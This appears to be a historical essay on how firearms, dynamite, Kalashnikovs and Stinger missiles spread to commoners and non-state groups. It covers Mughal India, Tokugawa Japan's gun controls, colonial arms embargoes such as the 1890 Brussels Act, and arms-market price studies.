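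### Armed villages in Mughal India

In North India, soldiering was an ordinary way for peasants to earn money. Dirk Kolff's *Peasants Fighting for a Living in Early Modern North India* calls this a military labour market, in which countrymen sold their services to whichever lord was paying. Some of them became known as Rajputs, a name that now refers to a group of warrior clans but was then closer to the name of an occupation. A man could serve for a while, go home and then serve somebody else, so no employer could count on a monopoly of trained men.

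In his book on Indian firearms, the historian Iqtidar Alam Khan describes two opposite effects of the matchlock musket in the Mughal Empire. It helped the central government control the country's internal resources. It also spread among peasant communities, and Khan explores the links between its spread and growing militancy in parts of the countryside. A tax collector with musketeers can frighten a village that has only spears, but he may have to negotiate with one that has muskets too.

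The emperor Akbar, who ruled from 1556 to 1605, liked guns and tested them himself, according to the Indian History Collective. But the nobles of Mewar, a Rajput kingdom, withdrew their support from their ruler, Vikramaditya, when he tried to arm his infantry with guns. A man with a sword wound also received twice as much compensation as a man with a gun wound.

It is hard to say how much these peasant musketeers mattered in battle. Mughal armies did not generally build their tactics around matchlocks, but historians have also paid little attention to the ordinary infantry. *War and the Non-Elite* (2022) criticizes historians for telling the empire's story mainly through the actions of its elites. The guns stayed in the villages, and the British East India Company did not disarm much of the countryside under its control until about 1818.

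### Wars between rulers put guns in commoners' hands

In all four cases, commoners gained weapons or experience because more powerful people were fighting each other. A ruler who expects his rival to hire musketeers has to hire some himself, even if he would rather peasants had no guns. When the war ends, he saves money by dismissing them, but they keep their skills, and he is reluctant to take their guns because he will probably need them again. If he treats them badly, they can go to another employer. The Mamluks had also found it hard to give up their slave gunners.

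The Ottoman evidence fits this explanation best, because Inalcik describes the whole cycle of hiring, discharge and revolt. India fits well too, although villagers there also had their own reasons to keep muskets. In Japan, a century of war between lords had created a market for the Saika gunners' services. Bohemia fits only in part. A foreign war gave future Hussites experience of cannon and wagon forts, but nobody had to recruit the Taborites, who armed themselves for a religious cause.

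### Did guns level society?

LibreTexts makes the usual argument that firearms had a levelling effect. Nobles owed their privileges partly to their role as mounted warriors, and when armed peasant infantry took over that role, the aristocracy often began to decline. But it also notes major exceptions. Guns did little to change the position of nobles in the Ottoman Empire and Ming China, which already had centralised governments, and Japan was another exception.

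When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494, armoured horsemen still made up between half and two-thirds of his army, according to Peifer. By the middle of the sixteenth century, foot soldiers in the French field army outnumbered cavalry by six to one. But nobles became the officers of the new armies and so kept command over the foot soldiers, who served for wages. Among commoners, Peifer says, those who gained were the merchants who traded in metal and guns and the educated townsmen who became gunsmiths, gunners and fortress designers.

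Heavy guns widened the gap in power between rulers and their subjects. A peasant could own a musket, but a siege train needed foundries, hired experts, draught animals and a steady income. French kings used theirs to take back Normandy and Gascony from the English, the dukes of Burgundy built artillery that few rebellious towns in Flanders could match, and Ferdinand and Isabella used guns to reduce the towns of Granada between 1482 and 1492. Neither nobles nor rebellious towns could still defy a king from behind high walls. Much of the money for cannon, and for fortresses that could withstand them, came from heavy taxes on peasants.

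Artillery did not guarantee victory. In 1456 Mehmed II brought 50,000 men and some of the best guns of the time to Belgrade, and John Hunyadi beat him with about 28,000 men, most of them poorly equipped peasants with no experience of war. Cannon were also of little use against people who had no walls to defend. The Anatolian bands could move on, which may be one reason the revolts lasted so long.

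In the long run, the outcome depended mostly on who could keep paying and supplying an army, and on whether the commoners stayed united. The Hussites lost when their coalition broke up, and the Osaka temple lost to an enemy who could afford a ten-year war. The Ottoman government could deal with rebel leaders one at a time because it had something to offer each of them. Indian villagers kept their guns longer, probably because for most of the period no single ruler was strong enough to disarm them.

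The commoners who rose furthest with the gun were probably the Janissaries, whom the state had taken as boys and trained as slave soldiers. As the army came to depend on musketeers, their officers sold places in the corps, and members went into business and brought in their relatives. In 1622 they killed the sultan Osman II after he tried to reform them. By the 1710–11 war with Russia, only 17 per cent of them went on campaign. Chiang also reports that they blocked the bayonet because it would have changed how they trained.

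## Did bans, disarmament and embargoes keep firearms from outsiders?

Rulers who armed commoners for a war often tried afterwards to limit who could own or carry the weapons. Few of these laws kept guns from outsiders altogether, though some left outsiders with fewer, older or harder-to-supply guns. In at least one domain in Japan, the usual example of a ban that worked, villagers had five times as many guns as the samurai.

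### A canon and a statute

In April 1139 at least 500 churchmen met in the Lateran basilica in Rome at the summons of Pope Innocent II, according to EWTN's *History and Text*. Canon 29 of this Second Lateran Council forbade Christians to use crossbowmen and archers against other Christians, on pain of anathema, a solemn form of excommunication. It covered ordinary bows too, though people often describe it as a ban on the crossbow. The canon distinguishes between targets by religion and does not mention rank, which gives little support to the idea that it was a defence of the nobility. Later writers have tended to see it that way because many crossbowmen were hired commoners who could kill a knight in armour. Anyone could still own a crossbow, and a Christian army could still use one against Muslims.

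Few rulers obeyed the ban. Popes seem to have issued similar bans in 1097 and again near the end of the twelfth century, and the repetition suggests that people ignored them. Richard I of England employed crossbowmen and died of a crossbow wound in 1199, and the French king hired Genoese crossbowmen for Crécy. The church could enforce its bans only by excommunication, and a prince who dismissed his crossbowmen would have been at a disadvantage against any neighbour who kept his.

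In 1541, Henry VIII's parliament reserved crossbows and handguns for people with a large income from land. According to the Firearms Research Center's *33 Hen. 8, ch. 6 (1541)*, anyone who illegally kept a crossbow, a handgun, or a related gun called a hagbut or demi-hake faced forfeiture or a payment of ten pounds. Parliament exempted everyone living within twelve miles of the Scottish border, who might have to fight at short notice. The government evidently objected much less to poor men having guns where it needed them to fight.

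The government also wanted commoners to go on using the longbow. A companion statute, reproduced in vLex's *Unlawful Games Act 1541*, opens with a petition from the makers of bows, bowstrings, arrows and arrowheads, who had their own living to protect. They wanted the king to suppress games that kept men from archery practice, and complained that people were disregarding an archery law from the third year of his reign, which Parliament had since made permanent. This is only indirect evidence, but Englishmen who ignored an order to practise archery may well have ignored the ban on keeping guns too. By the end of the century the government was replacing the militia's bows with firearms.

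### Noel Perrin's account of Japan

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that a whole society, Japan, once gave up firearms. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review in the college's alumni magazine, summarizes his account. The Portuguese brought matchlocks to Japan in 1543. In 1575 one side in a battle reportedly fielded 10,000 men with guns, though historians now think it had fewer, and about twenty years later the army that invaded Korea had 40,000. Nobody disputes that Japanese armies adopted firearms very fast. Perrin thought that by the time of the invasion Japan probably surpassed every European country in the number and quality of its guns and the skill of its gunners, though not in artillery.

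In Perrin's account, the Japanese began to abandon firearms in 1603. The samurai had spent their careers mastering the sword, spear and bow, and they objected violently to peasants who could quickly learn to kill them with guns. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1867, made gunmaking a state monopoly and permitted very little of it. This lasted until 1853, when an American squadron under Commodore Perry arrived and the Japanese saw that they could not defend themselves with medieval weapons. Kirkus Reviews, which dated the change to after 1637, called it history's one instance of "successfully turning back the clock".

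Perrin concluded that people can control technology if they choose to. Watt was not convinced that a feudal country, closed to foreigners and long at peace, could prove this. Perrin's book has still been influential. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, suggests that it appealed to readers who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons, and finds that both sides of the American gun debate use its story. Supporters of gun control cite Japan as a precedent, while David Kopel, a gun-rights advocate, cites it to argue that disarming a population requires a dictatorship.

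### Guns in Japanese villages

Since the 1980s many Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account. That account usually begins with the sword hunt of 1588, ordered by the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was then unifying the country. The first article of his order required villagers to surrender their swords, short swords, bows, spears and firearms. Enomoto points out that the second article mentioned only swords and short swords, and those were mostly what officials collected. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) reports that officials in a district near Osaka took 250 swords, 2,730 short swords and 26 guns in 1590. A list from Kaga province contains no guns.

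Officials in 1588 may not have looked very hard for guns. That fits later counts better than the other possibility, that villagers had few. The lord of Kumamoto surveyed part of his domain and found that villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the domain's samurai had 200. On Shiiba mountain, in the south, 955 households owned 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Hideyoshi seems to have wanted mainly to separate warriors from villagers, and for that purpose it mattered more who wore a pair of swords than who owned a gun.

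Some lords worried little about these guns, even after a rebellion. In 1637 villagers rose against their lords at Shimabara and Amakusa, in the far southwest. They could shoot well, probably because they hunted, and a government army of perhaps 120,000 men with cannon struggled to defeat them. About 37,000 rebels and family members are said to have died. The lord of Karatsu then confiscated 324 guns from the survivors in his territory. The government removed him for letting the rebellion happen, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back.

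In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, Howell (2009) argues that the authorities tolerated village guns because, for much of the Tokugawa period, people thought of them as farm implements. Villagers used them to frighten or kill animals that damaged the crops, not on each other. In Sanbagawa, a village in the hinterland of Edo (now Tokyo), local officials counted 94 guns in 1839, then counted again and found six more. One estimate puts 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation across Japan, but it is based on the number of samurai, so Howell thinks the true figure could be far higher.

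### Tokugawa control of gunmaking

Perrin was closer to the truth about the gunsmiths. Galindo García writes that in 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder. It told the smiths not to travel to other provinces or share their methods, and to report to Edo before selling a gun. When orders dwindled and smiths began to leave, the shogun appointed a magistrate to keep them there and paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not need to make illegal ones for money.

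The monopoly was incomplete, because the port of Sakai went on making guns under its own restrictions. Its smiths produced 3,883 in 1653, half a century after Perrin's date for the start of the decline. Later controls even increased demand by giving people a legal way to own a gun. In 1657 and 1661, officials around Edo confiscated unauthorised guns but recognised hunting and protecting crops as lawful uses. More people then applied for guns, and the number of registered guns peaked in 1666 and 1667. Output at Sakai fell to about 500 by the end of the century, after the shogun Tsunayoshi had extended the licensing rules to the whole country.

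Licensing removed a lot of guns. One survey of the Kishu domain recorded 8,013 guns that officials had confiscated, along with 3,983 hunting guns and 3,011 for scaring animals. But villagers who wanted to replace a worn-out gun had to wait for a permit that might never come, and some bought one secretly. In the late 1830s inspectors around Edo searched for these hidden guns, offering to register them without punishing anyone, and found some in 498 villages.

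Two of Perrin's observations still hold. Gunsmiths produced few new designs, because they had a captive market and farmers did not need better guns to deal with boars in their fields. People also rarely shot at each other in revolts, even though they had guns.

Fear explains part of this restraint. In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land and water, and threatened to wipe out any village that disobeyed. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither would fire on the other. Villagers usually rebelled to bargain over taxes, and when they brought guns they fired them as signals. A lord who shot at them risked losing his legitimacy. Villages also managed their own guns. One village declined to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish, and gave his gun to someone more trustworthy.

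Disgust at guns explains very little about Japan's restrictions on them. Eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls on shooting between 1608 and 1621, and samurai came to treat it as a martial art. In *Displaying Authority*, Lauro (2012) describes a painted screen showing the shogun's heir visiting a shrine in 1642 with ten matchlocks in scarlet leather covers. Lauro also traces the remark that guns were "for cowards alone" to a Spanish Jesuit who died in 1570, when Japanese armies were buying as many guns as they could.

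The arrangement depended on peace. The Tokugawa defeated their last domestic rivals at Osaka in 1615, and after the Shimabara rebellion Japan had no serious civil war and faced no foreign enemy for more than two centuries. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined the Dutch to an islet at Nagasaki, so neither a rebel nor a discontented lord could easily import arms. The lords kept their own arsenals and benefited from quiet villages. When order began to break down in the nineteenth century, gangs of landless men and masterless samurai frightened people in the countryside. Howell finds that villagers began to treat their guns as weapons again from the 1840s. Some villages asked for military training.

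Modern Japan's strict gun laws come instead from the Allied occupation, which in 1945 ordered the Japanese government to collect all weapons from civilians. The government tried to exempt swords and argued that the police already had civilian guns under control, but the Allies refused to compromise. By the end of March 1946, Enomoto reports, officials had taken 384,212 hunting rifles, 395,891 other rifles and 897,786 Japanese swords. Each prefecture seems to have gone through five or six rounds of collection. In some, occupation troops searched homes, and police spread rumours that they had special detectors. People still buried some weapons. A ban on most civilian ownership followed that June and, with changes, remains in force. It went much further than anything the shoguns attempted, and was possible because a foreign army was occupying a defeated country.

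### Rival sellers on the colonial frontiers

Governors on colonial frontiers lacked the shogun's control over the supply of guns. The gunmakers worked in Birmingham or Liège, beyond the governors' reach, and merchants could ship the guns through many ports. Silverman shows that Native buyers in North America played rival colonies off against one another. A colony that stopped its own traders from selling guns lost the fur business, and perhaps an ally, to a rival empire.

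*The Import of Firearms into West Africa 1750–1807* (Inikori, 1977) estimates that the region imported between 283,000 and 394,000 guns a year. This excludes the coast around the mouth of the Congo, which took about 50,000 a year by the historian Phyllis Martin's estimate. Even Inikori's lower figure comes to more than sixteen million guns over the whole period. Far fewer must have been in working order at any moment, since many were cheap guns that wore out. Inikori had to estimate the total from English trade figures alone, and his wide range reflects this.

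European merchants paid for slaves partly in guns, so a merchant who refused to supply guns would have lost business to his competitors. The cheapest guns got worse when competition was strongest, but there is no sign that the supply fell as a result. In the nineteenth century, African buyers on the lower Congo preferred cheap, smoothbore, muzzle-loading muskets. Their orders kept the small workshops of Liège in business and helped that town overtake Birmingham as the region's main supplier.

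New Zealand at first had no government to impose an embargo, and an outside power would have had to stop every ship to keep muskets from the Māori. The Ngāpuhi and other northern Māori got muskets before most of their neighbours because whalers and traders called at the Bay of Islands. The Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika visited England in 1820, came home by way of Sydney with a large stock of muskets, and led raids far to the south against people who had few. A tribe without guns risked destruction, so it would trade almost anything for them. The people Hongi had raided grew potatoes and prepared flax to exchange for muskets, and the raiding died down in the 1830s once most tribes had them.

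### Armies sell their old rifles

European governments made this harder still by re-equipping their own armies. Between the 1860s and the 1890s they replaced muzzle-loading rifles with single-shot breech-loaders, which a soldier could load quickly while lying down, and then replaced those with magazine rifles firing smokeless powder. France began the second change in 1886 and its rivals hurried to follow. Each change left governments with huge stocks of rifles that they no longer trusted against other European armies but that were still better than what most outsiders had. Governments sold these rifles to dealers to recover some of the cost of the new ones. Competition among the great powers put good second-hand rifles on the market roughly once a generation. Cold War governments later had a similar effect when they gave away arms for political reasons.

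The poet Arthur Rimbaud sold such guns. In December 1885 he wrote to his family that he was taking old percussion muskets from the Red Sea coast to Menelik, then king of Shewa in central Ethiopia. Armies had discarded them decades earlier, and he expected to charge Menelik several times what European dealers asked for them.

Menelik became emperor of Ethiopia in 1889 and soon had much better rifles. Italy supplied him with arms because it hoped to make his country a protectorate. French traders sold him more through their ports on the Gulf of Aden, partly because France did not want Italy to succeed. When he broke with the Italians, they invaded, and in March 1896 his army, which Italy had helped to arm, destroyed theirs at Adwa. The size of his army and the Italians' mistakes probably mattered as much as the rifles.

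Better rifles also made their owners more dependent on suppliers. Flintlocks could fire lead or even scrap, using coarse powder that was sometimes made locally. Breech-loaders needed factory-made metal cartridges, which few people outside the industrial countries could produce in quantity. An embargo on cartridges might therefore have worked where an embargo on rifles had failed, as long as every country that made cartridges took part.

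### The Brussels Act of 1890

On 2 July 1890, seventeen states signed the General Act of the Brussels Conference, which was mainly a treaty against the slave trade but also restricted firearms and spirits. UK Parliament's *General Act of the Brussels Conference relative to the African Slave Trade* lists Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal, Russia and the United States among the signatories, along with Persia, Turkey and Zanzibar. The Act came into force in August 1891, though U.S. Statutes at Large's *General Act—Slave Trade* gives April 1892 as the date it took effect in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Tugging the Reins of the Arms Trade* (1991) calls it the first international attempt to restrict the flow of arms.

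In a smaller attempt just before, Britain, Germany, Italy and Portugal blockaded the East African coast between the rivers Juba and Rovuma against arms shipments. Old Africa's *Arms Trade in East Africa*, a popular history, reports that the blockade never had much effect. In 1889, under British pressure, the sultan of Zanzibar forbade anyone to bring arms into his islands without a licence.

Article VIII of the Brussels Act prohibited the import of firearms, "especially of rifles and improved weapons", and of powder, balls and cartridges. According to the Qatar Digital Library's *File 5/6 I Brussels Conference and general rules and procedure*, the ban applied from the 20th parallel north to the 22nd parallel south, covering most of Africa between the Sahara and the Limpopo. The text in The Gazette justifies the ban by the part guns played in slave raiding and in wars between African peoples.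 The delegates probably believed this, but the ban also suited governments whose troops were about to occupy the interior.

There were large exceptions. Importers had to put guns in government-controlled public warehouses, but officials could then release some of them. People who took arms from the warehouses had to report every six months where they had sold them and how many were left. Flintlocks and ordinary gunpowder stayed legal except in regions where the slave trade was active. African buyers could therefore still get the kind of gun their grandfathers had used. The signatories mainly wanted to deny them the guns European soldiers now carried.

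The Act was probably most effective where one signatory held the coast and had officials inland who could inspect a warehouse or stop a caravan. Much of the zone met neither condition. In 1894 an MP asked how the government would enforce the rules in places such as Kavirondo and Kikuyu, which lay outside the British protectorates. According to Hansard, the reply was that Britain could act through the local chiefs and advise them to set up their own controls. Chiefs who wanted rifles had little reason to take that advice.

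Traders moved to places where enforcement was weaker, and Muscat, the Somali coast and the French port of Djibouti became centres of the trade. Muscat, in Arabia, lay outside the zone. Djibouti was inside it, but Article X of the Act made the port hard to close, because a signatory that held the coast could not refuse passage to arms bound for inland territory belonging to another member of the treaty. Ethiopia had no coast, and its emperor, Menelik, joined the Act at some point before August 1893. On paper, this gave him grounds to demand modern rifles through Djibouti, even though the treaty was meant to keep them from Africans.

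British officials wanted France to restrict all arms landed at Djibouti, including those that traders meant to ship elsewhere. But in correspondence held by the Qatar Digital Library, they admitted that Britain had previously let arms into Ethiopia, and that this could be seen as a breach of its 1888 agreement with France.

An entry in Archivführer Kolonialzeit's *Introduction of firearms and ammunition in Africa*, a guide to German colonial archives, records that Britain, France, Germany, Portugal, Spain and the Congo state again prohibited firearms imports in a new protocol of July 1908. The renewed prohibition suggests that the ban of 1890 had not been working well. The colonial powers continued to cooperate, however, and after the First World War they agreed informally to honour the terms of another arms convention, signed at Saint-Germain-en-Laye.

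### Suppliers, makers, holders and buyers

The cases differ in how many people could supply guns, who controlled their manufacture, whether those who already had them wanted the same thing, and how badly outsiders wanted them.

| Case | Suppliers | Control of gunmaking | Shared interest among holders | Demand among outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England after 1541 | Many | Weak | Low, because the crown needed gunners | Moderate, for hunting and defence |
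| Tokugawa Japan | Few, with foreign trade nearly closed | Strong at first, later leaky | High among the lords | High for farming, low for war until the 1840s |
| Native North America | Four rival empires | In Europe | Low | High |
| West Africa, 1750–1807 | Many merchants | In Europe | Low | High |
| New Zealand before 1840 | Any passing ship | Overseas | None | Very high |
| Brussels zone and Ethiopia | Many, despite the treaty | Mostly in Europe | Partial | High |

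The colonial cases suggest that controlling the manufacture of guns does little to keep them from outsiders unless the governments with that control cooperate. Native American nations, West African states and the Māori could not make modern guns in any quantity, and Europeans acting together could have cut off nearly the whole supply at almost any time. They never did, because each government feared its European rivals more than it feared the buyers. They came closest with the Brussels Act, but a single French-held port was still enough to supply the Ethiopian Empire.

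Japan is harder to interpret because several conditions favoured the ban at once: few suppliers, a government that paid gunsmiths not to work, lords who agreed with one another, and no war. This one case can't show which of these was essential. Villagers' hidden guns suggest that controlling manufacture was not enough, since people who needed a gun for their fields still found one. Peace seems to have mattered more, because villagers had guns all along but had no reason to point them at each other until the 1840s.

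Even a ban that let some guns through could affect which guns outsiders had. Tokugawa gunsmiths were still making matchlocks when Perry arrived, and the Brussels powers let flintlocks into Africa while they issued magazine rifles to their own troops. An old gun was good enough against a boar or a neighbour without one, but much less useful against a colonial army of the 1890s.

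## What changed when weapons became cheap factory goods?

In the nineteenth century, outsiders who wanted good rifles usually had to wait until European armies replaced their own. Dynamite reached outsiders sooner. Alfred Nobel invented it in the 1860s for civil engineering, and factories sold it to mines and railway builders. Bombers could buy or steal the same explosive the engineers used.

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a professor of international security, builds a theory of "lethal empowerment" on cases like this in *Power to the People*. She argues that the most surprising developments in warfare have come when a new technology coincided with a change in who could use it.

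### Closed and open innovation

In a later essay, *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin writes that innovation was closed for most of the twentieth century. Scientific and military elites could limit access to nuclear weapons and radar because these were secret, expensive and difficult to develop. When innovation is open, companies sell a new technology to anyone who will pay, and hobbyists tinker with it. Closed technologies have military and civilian users, while open ones have professionals, serious amateurs whom she calls "prosumers", hobbyists and ordinary consumers. She says that nuclear weapons "proliferate" and consumer electronics "diffuse", though Horowitz and others use "diffusion" for both.

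A government can open up a technology it once kept closed. The United States paid for much of the research behind the internet and the smartphone, and in Cronin's account it deliberately began sharing the results around 1993. She thinks the last comparable period of openness was the end of the nineteenth century, the time of Nobel and Guglielmo Marconi's radio. In her view, openness matters because it gives small groups three abilities that used to require a national army: mobilising people, striking at a distance, and making complex systems work together.

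Cronin also lists the traits that make a technology attractive to violent outsiders. T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine and military historian, gives ten of them in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (2020), his review of Cronin's book.

- Accessible: people can get it without belonging to an army.
- Cheap: a small group can pay for it and can afford to lose some.
- Simple to use: a recruit needs little training, so a lack of tacit knowledge is a minor obstacle.
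- Transportable: one or two people can carry it to where they want to use it.
- Concealable: they can do so without anyone noticing.
- Effective: it does enough damage to justify the risk of using it.
- Useful in many contexts: the same weapon serves for an ambush, a robbery or guarding a camp, so a group will buy it without a particular plan in mind.
- Part of a cluster: other technologies increase its effect, as newspapers did for bombs.
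- Symbolically resonant: it comes to stand for a cause. Mozambique has a Kalashnikov on its flag.
- Open to unexpected uses: defenders have not prepared for what the attackers do with it.

An army choosing a weapon would start with effectiveness, which is only one of the ten factors. This helps explain why outsiders often adopt weapons that professionals consider second-rate, as they did with the early handgun.

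The list is easier to apply in hindsight, because nobody can check in advance whether a technology is open to unexpected uses. Many household products are accessible, cheap, simple and easy to carry, yet terrorists ignore nearly all of them. Cronin's two historical cases also have a common weakness of this evidence: both weapons spread, so the cases leave out similar weapons that did not.

### Dynamite

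In 1881 the Russian revolutionaries of Narodnaya Volya, or "People's Will", killed Tsar Alexander II with a dynamite bomb. Two Irish-American groups, the Skirmishers and Clan na Gael, organised bombings in British cities that decade. Anarchists carried out hundreds more around the world. In 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed 30 people and wounded over 300.

Cronin gives several reasons for the spread of dynamite, including more factories, falling prices, "dynamite schools" and pamphlets, and a sensational popular press. Because of newspapers, a bomb that killed a handful of people could frighten a whole country. Hammes writes that successful bombings drew people to anarchism, and these recruits carried out more bombings and improved the methods. He says officials were repeatedly surprised because government experts had failed to build such small bombs and did not expect anyone else to succeed.

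Cronin's main evidence is that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives, as we would expect if supply limited the attacks. But a circle of that radius around a factory in Belgium or the Ruhr would take in several large industrial cities. Manufacturers also built near mines, railways and ports, where angry workers and newspaper reporters lived, so bombings and reports of them might have clustered there anyway. A stronger test would compare the change in bombings after a factory opened in a district with the change in similar districts that had none.

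European governments responded with explosives laws and political policing. Britain's Explosive Substances Act of 1883, passed during the Irish bombing campaign, made it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances. Cronin credits regulation with reducing the bombings in Europe. The United States did not regulate explosives in the same way, and according to Hammes's summary, attacks there continued until the country dealt with their social causes.

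The American figures are hard to interpret. Anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year, yet by 1908 the *New York Times* was reporting one a month in New York alone. Many of those bombers must have been neither anarchists nor unionists, and were perhaps ordinary criminals. Europe and America also differed in much more than their explosives laws, including their police forces and how governments treated trade unions. Regulation probably helped in Europe, since a bomber who has to steal dynamite or explain why he wants it is more likely to be arrested, but we can't tell from this comparison how much it helped.

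### The Kalashnikov

The AK-47 has most of the traits on Cronin's list, but it began as a closed technology. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed it in 1947 for the Soviet army, and for decades states made nearly all the copies. It became widely available because governments chose to give it away, license it or let others copy it.

The rifle suited people with little training and no workshop. According to Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007), its designers wanted Soviet soldiers to be able to operate and repair it in the Arctic with gloves on, and the same simplicity lets child soldiers use it in the African desert. It rarely fails, even after rough treatment, but it is less accurate than comparable rifles, has a shorter range and is less safe for the user. These faults matter less in a close ambush, and Hammes points out that insurgents usually chose when a fight began. At short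 range, the rifle gave them at least as much firepower as government troops, who had been used to having the advantage.

There are 50 to 100 million Kalashnikovs, and simple design can't be the only reason, because other assault rifles are almost as simple. The Survey, a research organisation in Geneva, suggests path dependence, in which a small early lead grows until switching becomes costly. The Kalashnikov gained its early lead because the Soviet design was not subject to copyright, so other countries could copy it, and because Moscow gave large stocks to friendly governments and rebels. Factories opened across the Warsaw Pact, in Egypt and in China. By the mid-2000s a Chinese factory could make a copy for an estimated $40.

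Copying without permission is common for other weapons too. Small Arms Survey (2008) counted at least 31 countries that made light weapons, such as mortars and portable rockets, under licence. Another 26 made foreign designs without a licence, or with one that had expired or whose status was unclear.

Governments also lost rifles they had meant to keep. Soldiers sold them, rebels captured them, and crowds looted the arsenals of Albania in 1997 and Iraq in 2003. A well-kept Kalashnikov can last fifty years, so a rifle that a government gives to one group of rebels may be used in several later wars.

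### What moves the price of a rifle

*Weaponomics*, by the economist Phillip Killicoat, was the first attempt to measure this market. He collected prices that buyers outside government paid or were quoted between 1986 and 2005, mostly from press and field reports. The Small Arms Survey chapter gives 326 observations from 115 countries.

| Region | Average price | Lowest | Highest | Observations |
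|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | $156 | $12 | $500 | 80 |
| Former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | $303 | $50 | $1,200 | 55 |
| Americas | $520 | $25 | $2,400 | 47 |
| Asia | $631 | $40 | $6,000 | 81 |
| Middle East | $869 | $150 | $3,000 | 29 |
| Western Europe | $927 | $225 | $1,500 | 34 |

Killicoat then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Rifles cost more where the government was effective and where average incomes were higher. Prices also rose with distance from Moscow, which suggests that transport from the original source still mattered. Rifles cost less in countries with a recent civil war, because guns from that war were still around.

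Rifles also cost less where neighbouring countries spent heavily on their armies. Some of that money probably bought rifles for rebels across the border, and some of the neighbours' own rifles were lost through corruption or capture. A neighbour's military budget may therefore undermine a country's strict gun laws, much as the port of Djibouti undermined the Brussels Act.

African prices were about $200 below the world average even after Killicoat allowed for the other factors, and he attributes this gap to porous borders. But he had no direct measure of porousness, so he used whether a country was in Africa as a proxy, reasoning that African countries have more neighbours and that people generally think their borders are easier to cross. The $200 gap would therefore also include the effects of anything else that African arms markets have in common.

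Surprisingly, the collapse of the Soviet Union had no clear effect on rifle prices. The average price was $402 in the late 1980s and $393 in the early 1990s, and then rose. Killicoat thinks this is because dealers had been reselling rifles given away by the superpowers throughout the Cold War, so the rifles were already on the market. He warns that he had only 45 observations from before the collapse, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

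Prices also respond quickly to events. In Iraq, a Kalashnikov cost $80 to $150 before the 2003 invasion, and $50 to $80 after the army fell apart and people seized its weapons. By 2006, Iraqis were buying rifles for protection, crime and war, and a basic one cost $400 to $800.

Later researchers collected prices directly from dealers. Small Arms Survey's *Price Watch* (2013) reports that in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2011 and 2012, a factory-made AK-47 or close variant cost $1,205 on average, while a copy from a local workshop cost $148. In Lebanon, the shortened AKS-74U, known there as the "Bin Laden" because he posed with one, sold for $4,073, about two and a half times the price of an ordinary Kalashnikov. The higher price for a gun less accurate than the full-length rifle seems to support Cronin's point about symbols, but the Bin Laden association may account for only part of the difference.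 The AKS-74U also fires a newer type of cartridge, and in Pakistan a plain AK-74 using the same cartridge cost more than twice as much as the older models.

### The Stinger missiles

A patron can give outsiders weapons they could never make or afford. In 1986 the United States began supplying Stinger missiles to the mujahideen, Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet occupation. A Stinger is an anti-aircraft missile that one person can carry and fire. According to Slate, the CIA had opposed the idea because it feared Soviet retaliation against Pakistan, from which it was supporting the rebels. Senator Dennis DeConcini worried that the rebels would share the missiles with terrorists. Congress approved the plan anyway, and the CIA shipped 300 missiles that year and 700 the next.

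The guerrillas received training in how to use the missiles as well as the missiles themselves. They are credited with shooting down 250 to 275 Soviet aircraft, but that number is probably too high. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993) cites an estimate that they had fired at most about 250 missiles, so nearly every shot would have had to hit. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015) notes that people still argue over whether the missiles forced the Soviets to leave.

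The CIA relied on Pakistan's intelligence service to distribute the Stingers, and Slate reports that the service kept some for itself. Slate also describes an ambush in which Iranian Revolutionary Guards took several dozen, but Small Arms Survey's *Big Issue, Big Problem?* (2004) puts the total that reached Iran at 16 to 30. American officials tried to keep count, and one told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that they would not issue a second missile until they had seen that the first had been fired. This gave the United States some control, but only as long as the guerrillas wanted more missiles. Once the Soviets had gone, guerrilla commanders had little to lose by keeping their remaining missiles.

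After the guerrillas took Kabul in 1992, the CIA tried to buy the Stinger missiles back. It had $10 million at first and asked for another $55 million in July 1993, for a total of about twice what the missiles had originally cost. By then a Stinger that had cost $25,000 to $30,000 was selling for more than $100,000 on the black market, and the CIA's offers helped push up the price. Alan Kuperman, who wrote a history of the programme, pointed out that a seller could use the money to buy cheaper anti-aircraft missiles and other arms. Rival commanders also valued Stingers as status symbols.

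Nobody knows how many came back. The 2004 study estimates that 200 to 600 were never returned, but Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015) reports that the CIA recovered only a few dozen. If that is right, and the guerrillas fired about 250, more than 600 were missing.

Missing Stingers did less damage than many people feared. Several governments and armed groups obtained them, and a UN investigation blamed one for shooting down an Italian supply plane in the early 1990s. In October 2001 US intelligence thought the Taliban had about 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in '80s*. Washington Monthly (2021) mentions a dozen reports, in documents WikiLeaks published in 2010, of possible attacks on coalition aircraft with heat-seeking missiles. Even if all of these were real attacks, a dozen is a small number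 for a war of that length.

Lack of skill limited armed groups' use of shoulder-fired missiles. State armies train operators on simulators that armed groups are not known to have. In 2002, attackers fired two Soviet-designed missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa and missed, reportedly through their own error. Age was another limit, though experts disagreed about how fast the missiles decayed. In 2001 some officials said the batteries lasted four or five years, while a declassified Pentagon document said at least ten. Americans who tested recovered Stingers found that they still worked.

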